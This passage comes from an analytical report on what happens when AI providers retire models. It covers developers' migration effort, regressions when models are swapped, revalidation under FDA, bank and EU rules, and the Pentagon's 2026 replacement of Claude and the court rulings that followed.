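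In Kim's data, only 9% of late migrations came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. (The 39-day median is shorter because it includes migrations made before the shutdown.) Fewer than half of the late migrations were clearly repairs, so the data don't fully support Kim's conclusion that a retired model typically leaves an application broken for weeks. A developer whose customers are complaining will presumably act faster than one with an abandoned demonstration; Claras restored its service in less than a day.

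An emergency could still last longer for some businesses than Claras's outage did, because most developers have little practice in changing providers. Of the 2,236 commits that named a new model, only 8% switched to another company's. Between 68% and 74% stayed with the provider that had retired their model, usually by adopting the successor it recommended, and 16% added a second provider. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to switch providers. If a provider had to withdraw the successor too, most of these developers would have to make an unfamiliar kind of change under pressure.

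### How much work a migration takes

For most applications, the change to the code is small. Kim sorted the migrations by the type of software they affected, using the code itself as a guide:

| Type of application | Commits | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only: sends the model instructions and uses its answer | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent: lets the model operate other software | 506 | 5 | 63 |
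| Retrieval: finds relevant documents and sends them to the model | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned: uses a version trained on the developer's examples | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because the developer has to repeat the extra training on the new model. The figure of 693 lines is uncertain because it comes from only 62 commits. Among the migrations the two researchers confirmed as genuine, the medians for agent, retrieval and fine-tuned applications were all between 224 and 411 lines. These applications still needed more work than prompt-only ones, but the ranking among the three is less certain. Developers of the more complex applications had more to do but weren't much more punctual. Migrations of fine-tuned applications were late 65% of the time, against 73% for prompt-only ones.

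In 94% of the migrations, developers had to edit the program itself because they had written the model's name directly into it. In 26%, they had to edit three or more files. These figures probably exaggerate how common the practice is, because a developer who keeps the model's name in a server setting can change it there without making a commit, and Kim's search would miss that migration.

Line counts are also a poor measure of effort. Developers credited an AI coding assistant in 43% of the matched commits, so writing the new lines may have taken very little time, but checking them can take much longer. In *a deprecated API took down our chat for 3 hours* (2025), a developer describes an outage that began when an old Anthropic interface for measuring the length of a text stopped working. The repair took 30 minutes, and testing and validation took another two and a half hours. No model had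 changed, so the developer didn't have to check whether a new one gave worse answers.

Most developers in Kim's sample don't seem to have checked this systematically. Only 4.5% of the matched commits mention a set of tests for comparing results, and only 11% add any code that checks or evaluates an output. Some developers may have tested the new model by hand or kept their tests elsewhere. The others would have restored their application without knowing which tasks it now did worse.

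## Why is a newer model not a drop-in replacement?

A newer model can be better than the old one on average but worse at the particular tasks an application needs. Software also comes to rely on how a model words, formats and scores its answers, and these details change from one model to the next.

A *drop-in replacement* is a model that a deployer could adopt by changing only the model name in its requests. Providers sometimes use the phrase loosely. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 a "drop-in upgrade" for Opus 4.8 but lists two changes that can break existing code. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* calls the move from Fable 5.1 "mostly drop-in" and lists four such changes. OpenAI, by contrast, told developers to treat GPT-5.5 as "a new model family to tune for, not a drop-in replacement" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

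### How software comes to depend on a model's habits

Developers usually write a prompt by trial and error, changing the wording until the model does what they want, so the finished prompt suits that model. Badagi and colleagues describe a prompt as a specification of behavior that each model may interpret differently. A user's question may pass through separate prompts that check it for safety, classify it, rewrite it, answer it and format the answer, and changing the model can affect every one of them.

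Tuning a prompt for one model doesn't reliably help another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts optimized for one model improved a different model's results on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened them in 16. On a logical inference test in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for a different model mostly made no difference or did harm, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. Very short prompts can be especially likely to fail on other models. In one test in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), a prompt cut down to the minimum one Qwen model needed failed on all five other models.

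Other software often reads a model's answer before any person does. A *parser* is code that extracts information from text in an expected format, such as a list in square brackets. If a new model adds a polite sentence before the list, a person will skip over it, but the parser may fail. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists such formatting failures among the recurring problems that follow model updates.

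An application may also rely on the probabilities that some models can report for each word of an answer. A deployer that uses a model to sort complaints might send any case with a probability below 90% to a human. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting these probabilities unless they turn the model's reasoning off. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so a deployer moving to either model would need another way to decide which cases a human should see.

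When a fine-tuned model is retired along with its base model, the deployer can't always recreate it on the newest model. CometAPI, which resells access to models, lists GPT-6 Astra as not supporting fine-tuning. A deployer that wanted to use Astra would have to put its training examples into the prompt instead, and test whether that worked as well as fine-tuning did.

### Depending on a flaw

Developers build some parts of an application to compensate for the old model's weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that older prompts often spell out every step because earlier models needed more help staying on track. With GPT-5.5, the extra instructions can make answers worse.

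An application can depend on a flaw that a newer model fixes. OpenAI says its earlier models tended to fill gaps in their instructions with assumptions, while GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification. Somebody chatting with the model may well prefer to be asked, but when an application runs overnight with nobody there to answer, the question stops the work. OpenAI offers developers a prompt that encourages Astra to carry on without asking.

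A model withdrawn for cause can be hard to replace. Suppose a provider removes a model because it is too willing to write code for cyberattacks, and a security company has built a testing tool that relies on that willingness. A safe successor would refuse some of the tool's requests by design. Even with a year's notice, the company might not find an equivalent, because the behavior it needs is what the provider is trying to remove.

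### Better on average, worse on some tasks

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how much an average score can hide. They used 900 questions: 500 on graduate-level knowledge, 100 on olympiad mathematics, and 300 that test whether a model follows precise instructions. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each question 50 times, changing only the model's name in the request.

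A model can answer the same question differently each time. If the old model gets a question right once and the new one gets it wrong once, that may be chance. Each model therefore got fifty attempts at each question, which show how often it answers correctly.

Xu and Wu count a question as reliably regressed if the share of correct answers falls by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test shows that the fall is unlikely to be chance. For example, a question counts if the old model answers it correctly 45 times out of 50 (90%) and the new one 30 times (60%). The *reliable-regression share* is the percentage of questions that regressed in this way, and the *reliable-improvement share* is the percentage that improved by the same standard. As a check, Xu and Wu shuffled the two models' answers at random 1,000 times, and their method found no reliable changes in the shuffled data.

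| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
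| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on the instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, to 64.6%. Of the 300 questions, 34 reliably improved, 25 reliably regressed, 167 stayed about the same, and 74 had inconclusive results. Despite the higher average, the new model would be worse for a product that depended on instructions like those 25. Lowering the regression threshold from 20 points to 10 only raises the share of regressed questions from 8.3% to 9.0%.

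Formatting also matters in the instruction-following test, which scores each answer twice. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, while loose scoring first removes superficial differences in formatting. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell from 64.6% to 60.7%, but the loose score stayed at about 69.7%. Sol followed the substance of the instructions as well as GPT-5.5 but got the exact format wrong more often. This is a regression for an application with a strict parser, but it hardly matters if a person reads the answers.

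Most deployers would probably see less change than these figures suggest. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes failed, because a question that every model always gets right can't reveal a difference. They also studied only one company's models.

### A migration that went well

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe a full migration at Verint, a business software company. Its question-answering service mainly helps contact center staff while they deal with customers, and it handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. The service sends the model a question and some relevant documents. The model has to answer only from those documents, in a fixed format that includes a way to say it doesn't know. Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement, and went through six steps:

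1. Choose candidates that pass the company's checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. Eleven models did.
2. Eliminate models that can't keep to the required format. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models failed. Qwen3-32B struggled too, until the team added examples of the format to its prompt.
3. Run the remaining models on test questions, count how often each says it doesn't know, and compare its accuracy with Claude 3 Haiku's.
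4. Eliminate models that are less accurate, slower or much more likely to say they don't know. Nova Micro, Nova Lite and Gemma 3 27B went because the team couldn't be confident that they improved on Haiku's accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went because it took 1.7 to 1.9 seconds to respond, against Haiku's 1.1 to 1.2.
5. Check the style of the answers, and adjust the prompt if necessary. The team dropped Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, which raised its share of badly styled answers from 2.1% to 7.5% on Verint's own questions.
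6. From what is left, choose models that cover every region and type of input, then decide on price and quality.

Five models reached the last step. Claude Haiku 4.5, the obvious successor, was the most accurate, but it cost more and wasn't available in every region. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for tasks that involve files.

The team applied its accuracy rule more strictly than planned. It had intended to eliminate models that were measurably worse than Haiku, but it also eliminated Gemma, whose estimated accuracy was slightly higher than Haiku's, because the estimate was too uncertain. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that they may have ruled out some suitable models because their test sets were small.

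### Checking the automatic judge

Grading every answer by hand would have been too slow, so the team used an AI model as a judge. To check its reliability, they compared five automatic scores with the verdicts of three people who graded 146 answers by hand. The best of the five came from a judge that saw the full source documents as well as the expected answer. On Verint's own questions, it accepted 90.5% of the correct answers but also 37.5% of the wrong ones. A common alternative, which measures whether the documents support an answer, accepted 75% of the wrong ones.

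Casey and colleagues used these error rates to correct the judge's verdicts. Let *t* be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before the judge sees it, Bayes' theorem gives:

probability that an accepted answer is correct = *t* / (*t* + *f*)

probability that a rejected answer is correct = (1 − *t*) / (2 − *t* − *f*)

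With *t* = 0.905 and *f* = 0.375, these probabilities are about 71% and 13%. If the judge accepts 10 more answers per 100 from the new model than from the old one, the estimated gain is 10 × (0.71 − 0.13), or about 6 correct answers. The team repeated the calculation with many plausible values of *t* and *f* to get a range. On Verint's questions, Qwen3-32B was an estimated 9.8 points more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 16.2 points.

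The assumption of even odds is questionable because most of the answers that people graded were correct. A standard correction divides the gap in acceptance rates by *t* − *f*, which would turn the same 10-point gap into about 19 points. Verint's method therefore probably understates the differences between models, including when a replacement is worse. Its ranking of the models is more trustworthy than its estimates of the gaps between them.

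### Did the old prompt still work?

Verint's old prompt, developed for Claude 3 Haiku, transferred well. With only the formatting examples added, it allowed Qwen3-32B to beat Haiku. The team also tried five rewritten prompts on Nova 2 Lite: two written by hand, one from Amazon's prompt-optimization tool and two from an optimization program called MIPROv2. None was clearly better than the original. The MIPROv2 prompts improved accuracy on Verint's own questions, but they also roughly tripled how often the model responded that it didn't know, and the accuracy gain disappeared on a public test.

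This is good evidence that a deployer doesn't always need to rewrite its prompts, at least for an application that gives the model all the information it needs. It is weaker evidence that nothing got worse. The team could easily have missed regressions like those Xu and Wu found, because it compared overall accuracy and its own test set had only 51 questions.

In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe their company's product, Tursio, which turns plain-English questions into database queries. Its developers had refined its prompts on GPT-4-32k until it passed every test. With the same prompts, it passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

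Although those figures sound high, small declines matter more when an application has many steps. Tursio makes an average of 33 requests to models for each question a user asks. Suppose a new model gets one request in a hundred wrong, independently of the others, and any mistake makes the whole question fail. Then about 28% of users' questions would fail (1 − 0.99^33). Tursio's tests don't show the actual rate.

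Many of the failures came from GPT-4.1 taking instructions more literally. When asked about a trend "over time", GPT-4-32k would infer that the results should be in date order, but GPT-4.1 often left the ordering out. GPT-4.1 also changed column names so they no longer matched the database. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes broke the required format or added messages such as "could not find", which Tursio's parser couldn't interpret.

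The developers fixed these problems by stating in the prompts what GPT-4-32k had inferred. Prompts of a few lines grew to about a page, with explicit rules for formatting and for what to return when there was nothing to report. GPT-4.1 then passed every test. The first migration took a couple of months, but the procedure they developed cut this to a couple of weeks. Both perfect scores slightly overstate performance, since the developers had adjusted the prompts until the tests passed. They recognized this and built a further set of 110 questions, based on real use, for later migrations.

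### One upgrade, opposite effects

The same upgrade can improve a model's performance with one prompt and worsen it with another. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studied models that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers kept the prompts fixed, switched between successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. One prompt asked for a grade directly. The other used a rubric, in which the model rated how well the passage answered a series of questions and those ratings determined the grade.

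With the direct prompt, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 56% to 36% on one set of queries and from 60% to 39% on another. With the rubric, the same upgrade raised agreement from 39% to 45% and from 50% to 51%. Testing the upgrade with one prompt would not have reliably predicted its effect with the other.

Under the direct prompt, GPT-4o mini was right and GPT-5 mini was wrong in 28% of cases. This must mean 28% of all grades, or about half of those GPT-4o mini got right. Yu and colleagues describe it as 28% of the older model's correct grades, but agreement fell too far for that to be possible.

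Smaller updates caused fewer regressions. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of grades regressed under the direct prompt. This is one of the switches Google made without warning in October 2026, so the rerouting may have done little harm to applications with similar tasks. In small updates, grades were usually less stable under the rubric than under the direct prompt. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, for example, 11.5% of grades regressed under the rubric and 4.8% under the direct prompt.

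Yu and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify the regressions among Gemini Flash models. It classified a third of the regressions under the rubric as cases where a newer model graded a slightly relevant passage as completely irrelevant (0). An application that discards everything graded 0 would lose useful results after such an update, even though the scale and prompt hadn't changed. In another 18% of these regressions, the model's final grade contradicted its own sound reasoning. These proportions are rough because people checked only 50 of the classifications.

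### How to compare an old model with its replacement

Badagi and colleagues recommend that a deployer change the model first and the prompts afterward. If it changes both together, it can't tell which change caused a problem. They also recommend checking inputs that failed until somebody adjusted the prompt, because the adjustment may not work on the new model.

Settings can also change without developers noticing. Claude Opus 5.5 uses a medium level of reasoning effort by default and Fable 5.2 a high one, so a request that doesn't specify a level will run differently after a switch between them. Anthropic advises developers to set the level explicitly. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends that developers moving to that model test their current reasoning setting and the one below it.

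Running each test once isn't enough to identify regressions reliably. Xu and Wu picked one answer per question from each model to see what a single run would have shown. Across the nine comparisons, the single run showed a change from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions. It also showed 88 such changes on questions that hadn't reliably regressed, so half of the apparent regressions a deployer saw would be doubtful.

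Running each test 50 times can be expensive, since 200 tests on two models would take 20,000 requests. A reasonable compromise is to run the tests whose failure would do the most harm 50 times, and the rest a few times. Repeating only the tests that fail on the first run would cost less, but it would miss regressions in tests that happened to pass the first time.

The comparison also needs results from the old model. Verint could use Claude 3 Haiku as its standard of acceptable quality because Haiku was still running. After a sudden withdrawal, a deployer could compare the new model only against answers it had already saved.

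### Which applications are hard to move?

Applications that summarize documents or draft emails are among the easiest to move to a newer model, because they give the model the information it needs and pass its answer to a person, who can tolerate differences in wording. A strict format makes the move somewhat harder, but Verint's experience with Qwen3-32B suggests that a few examples in the prompt can solve the problem.

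Moving to a newer model is harder if other software acts on the model's answers, if many requests depend on one another, or if the application relies on assumptions the old model made without being told to. Tursio had all three problems. Applications that use fine-tuning or score thresholds are also hard to move.

In an emergency, a company with a simple drafting tool could reasonably switch models the same day and look for problems afterward. A company like Tursio would have to choose between using a replacement it hadn't properly tested and keeping its product offline. Even its improved procedure takes a couple of weeks and covers only the technical work. Regulated businesses may also need formal approval for the new model, and users attached to the old one may not accept a replacement however well it performs.

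## What has to be approved again when the model changes?

When a deployer replaces the model inside an approved system, it usually has to test the system's performance again and sometimes needs a regulator's permission. The rules vary by industry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance, US bank regulators leave most decisions to the bank, and the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". The US military, which has its own approval process, took about seven months to replace Claude in 2026.

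### Which evidence carries over

Suppose a hospital approves a diagnostic tool because it correctly flagged 92 of 100 test patients. If the manufacturer replaces the model that produced those results, nobody knows whether the tool would still flag 92 patients, or the same ones. Better benchmark scores don't settle this, since Xu and Wu found that a model can improve on average while getting reliably worse at some questions.

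Some of the old evidence still applies. If the hospital checked that the tool encrypts patient records and that only authorized staff can open it, a new model doesn't change that. But the manufacturer has to measure again how accurate the tool is, what kinds of mistakes it makes, and how its performance differs between groups of patients. Human supervision may also need to be reviewed, because a nurse who has learned to catch the old model's typical mistakes may not notice the new one's.

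This repeated testing and approval is called *revalidation*. Google's practice of rerouting requests to a newer model is riskier for a regulated business than for most others, because it puts a new model into an approved system without revalidation.

### Medical devices

A US manufacturer that changes a medical device has to decide whether the change needs the FDA's permission. It does if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the device's intended use. A new model in a diagnostic tool would probably meet the first condition, because the model produces the diagnosis. The manufacturer would then have to submit a new application. For the most common type, the 510(k), the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer spends answering questions.

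In 2022 Congress created a way to avoid this wait. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as they pass the agreed tests.

In its guidance on AI devices, finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks that these plans cover specific changes the manufacturer can test. Retraining the same model on more scans fits well. A plan to adopt whatever a provider releases next year is much harder to write, because the manufacturer can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet. It might do better to name an existing model as a substitute and test both from the start.

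Plenty of hospital software isn't a medical device. A hospital that uses a model to schedule appointments doesn't need the FDA's permission to change the model, though the hospital may have its own approval process.

### Banks

The main US guidance for banks is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in April. It replaced a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

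The regulators don't define a significant change. They expect a bank to validate a model before first using it, and to time later validations according to the model's purpose and how often and how much it changes. The bank is responsible even for models it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret, but it can hire outsiders to test them.

None of this has a deadline. A bank with an urgent business need can start using a model before validation is complete. The regulators then expect the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider safeguards such as restricting the model's use. The sudden loss of a model could plausibly count as an urgent need.

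However, the guidance doesn't cover AI agents or generative AI models such as Claude and GPT. The regulators left them out because they are new and changing quickly. A bank that replaces the model in its customer service assistant therefore has to rely on its own rules. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, though regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

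The regulators may fill this gap. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the other regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use generative AI and agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). A separate OCC framework (2026) is meant to help bank examiners evaluate what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence" in areas such as lending, payments and fraud detection. It includes sections on model risk, outside vendors and testing.

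### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A company must show that a high-risk system meets these requirements before selling it, a process called a *conformity assessment*. It has to repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that meets two conditions:

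1. The company didn't foresee or plan the change in the original assessment.
2. The change affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or alters the purpose for which the company assessed it.

A new model could easily meet the second condition, because the requirements include accuracy and robustness. The first condition gives companies a reason to plan ahead. If a recruitment company's original assessment covers a switch to a specified replacement model, the company has a good argument that the switch isn't a substantial modification.

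The Act calls the company that puts the finished system on the market the "provider". In this example, the provider is the recruitment company, not the model's developer, so the recruitment company has to do the reassessment even though it did not retire the model. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the same duties.

The Act doesn't specify how long a reassessment should take. Companies assess most high-risk systems themselves, so the time depends mainly on their own testing. Some biometric systems, however, need an outside body's approval. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending.

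| | Significant change | Who must act | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in intended use | Manufacturer, then the FDA unless an accepted plan covers the change | FDA target of 90 days for a 510(k); no FDA wait under an accepted plan |
| US banks | Not defined; generative AI is outside the guidance | Bank | No set period |
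| EU high-risk systems | Unplanned, and affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Company that sells the system, or a customer that modifies it; sometimes an outside body | No set period |

### A hospital tool with 60 days' notice

A hypothetical company has a tool that reads emergency department notes and warns staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA has cleared the tool, which uses a hosted model. The model's provider announces that it will shut it down in 60 days. The timings below are invented, except for the 60 days and the FDA's 90-day target.

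1. Days 1 to 5: The company checks whether its change control plan covers the replacement model.
2. Days 6 to 35: It runs both models on saved notes from patients whose diagnoses are known. It compares how many sepsis cases each model misses, how many false alarms it raises, and whether it does worse for some groups, such as older patients. If it changes the prompt, it has to repeat the tests.
3. Day 36, if the plan covers the change and the new model passes: The company updates the tool and informs its hospitals. They have 24 days to run their own checks and train staff before the old model shuts down.
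4. Day 40, if the plan doesn't cover the change: The company applies to the FDA. If the FDA meets its target and has no questions, the company gets a decision on day 130.

On the second path, the hospitals lose the tool for at least 70 days. Their staff can go back to looking for sepsis without it, but they may be out of practice, and the hospitals may have reorganized their work around its warnings. With six months' notice, the FDA's decision would arrive about 53 days before the shutdown. A notice period that suits an ordinary app can therefore be much too short for a regulated product.

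Suppose the provider discovers a dangerous flaw and shuts down the model immediately. The hospitals would be without the tool for 35 days if the plan covers the replacement, and for 130 days if it doesn't. The company would have good reason to ask the provider for more time, and the provider would have to weigh missed sepsis cases against the harm the flaw could do elsewhere.

### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

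The US military's removal of Claude is an example of replacing a model across many approved systems. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to get a security clearance for classified work. Each new Claude model also needed its own approval, even though the supplier was the same. The Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and outside cloud companies tested each one's security and compared its answers with those of earlier models and people.

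Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, and for a time the only large language model publicly known to run on them. It was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, but it wasn't connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, described Claude as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an independent agent.

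The dispute was about limits on Claude's use. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that already depended on it, like the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3. Days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about September 1.

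Many civilian agencies cut off access much sooner. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models from its systems within about a week. Part of the Department of Energy told its teams to pause work that used them. These agencies presumably had less built around Claude, although some may have accepted the disruption. On March 2, three days *after* the president's order, the health department told its staff to work out what depended on Claude.

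### Predictions of a slow removal

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the model itself was simple. The slow part would be disconnecting each integration separately, reviewing the replacement's security, and learning how a different model fails. Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. She expected the change to be hardest for those who used Claude most, because they had built the most customized procedures and knew its weaknesses best.

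Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors in March for a story carried by Air Force Times. One contractor thought recertifying systems that ran on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, which uses prompts and automated workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool.

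Some users were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows, and the information chief at one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another company or remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back easily. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel.

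These accounts describe real difficulties but may exaggerate them. The people Reuters spoke to generally preferred Claude and opposed the order. They were also predicting how long the work would take when most of it had barely begun.

### Did the Pentagon meet its deadline?

The Pentagon missed its deadline, but by much less than the longest estimates had implied. On September 10, just over a week after the deadline, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. Maven had moved "months ago", and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

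On October 11 Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the military now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The Spanish news report *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) says the removal was completed more than a month after the deadline and that nobody has explained the delay.

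Both officials had reasons to describe the change as painless. Michael had written the memo justifying Anthropic's designation, and Palantir sells customers the ability to switch models. Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael and the contractor could both be right, since the companies released new models between their statements.

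The military may have made the change faster than Saunders estimated because senior officials made it a priority and OpenAI had announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. Claude's limited role probably helped too, because a chatbot is easier to replace than an agent that controls other software. Saunders may also have been thinking of changing a whole system, which is more demanding than changing only its model.

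Less reassuringly, the military may have shortened its usual tests. Michael and Sankar described how much work had moved, but not how thoroughly anyone had tested the replacements. Seven months is therefore how long it took to stop using Claude. Full revalidation may have taken less time, or may still be going on.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in Anthropic's favor under the older and narrower law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. The court found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that the designation had no sound basis because Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model once it was running in the military's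 systems. But it noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so the ruling didn't require anyone to keep using Claude.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation, two to one. That designation relied on a 2018 law that the majority read more broadly, as covering manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well. But Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

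The appeals court majority's reasoning reflects a fear of dependence. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A customer with this fear has reason to avoid providers that restrict or withdraw their models for safety. If other customers reasoned the same way, a provider could lose business just for reserving the power to do so.

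On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided on the request as of late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law still stands, and the military has stopped using Claude in its classified systems. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon might not return to Claude, since it could still prefer its new suppliers.

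### Would a dangerous model have gone sooner?

The Pentagon removed Claude because of a contract dispute, not because anyone had found a defect in it. The Pentagon gave the order and set the timetable, and Anthropic offered to help with the transition. The case is evidence of how deeply a model can become embedded in an organization's work, but it doesn't show how a provider would handle a flaw.

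The government officially treated Claude as a national security threat but kept using it for more than six months, including to support operations in the conflict with Iran. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing it during the transition. This could mean that dependence delays the removal of a product even when the customer considers it dangerous.

But the government may not have considered Claude very dangerous. The US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that, the day after the formal designation, Michael had told Anthropic they were "very close" to an agreement. The court also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April. If officials had expected Claude to fail in combat, they might have removed it much faster despite the disruption.

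The military also had advantages that it would lack in an emergency. The old model kept working while staff tested other models, and several companies were eager to replace it. Because the replacements came from other companies, they didn't share whatever flaws Claude had.

Michael has since called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model. If Anthropic had discovered a serious flaw in Claude in early 2026, the military might have had no other approved model to switch to on its classified networks. It would then have had to keep using the flawed model, rush an untested one into service, or do the work by hand.

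## Who can withdraw a model that runs on someone else's systems?

A provider can directly switch off a model only if it runs the model itself. If a cloud company runs it, the provider needs that company's cooperation. If the public can download the weights, nobody can withdraw every copy.

The table lists the arrangements in order of how much control the provider has, from most to least. A *platform* is a cloud company that sells access to other companies' models.

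| How customers get the model | Who holds the weights | Who can stop the service | Whose notice rules apply | How a customer can delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | Provider | Provider | Provider's | Pay for dedicated capacity, if offered |
| Cloud platform | Platform, or the provider on the platform's machines | Whichever of them operates the model | The operator's | Use a platform or region with a later date |
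| Capacity reserved for one customer | Provider or platform | Provider or platform | Usually the ordinary rules, sometimes a private contract | Negotiate a private contract |
| Another company's product | Usually the provider or a platform | That company, or whoever runs the model | That company's, within its supplier's limits | Connect its own account with the supplier, if the product allows it |
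| Private or disconnected installation | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor | The contract's | Keep running the model |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy | Each holder, for its own copy | None | Keep running the model |

### Who operates a model on a cloud platform?

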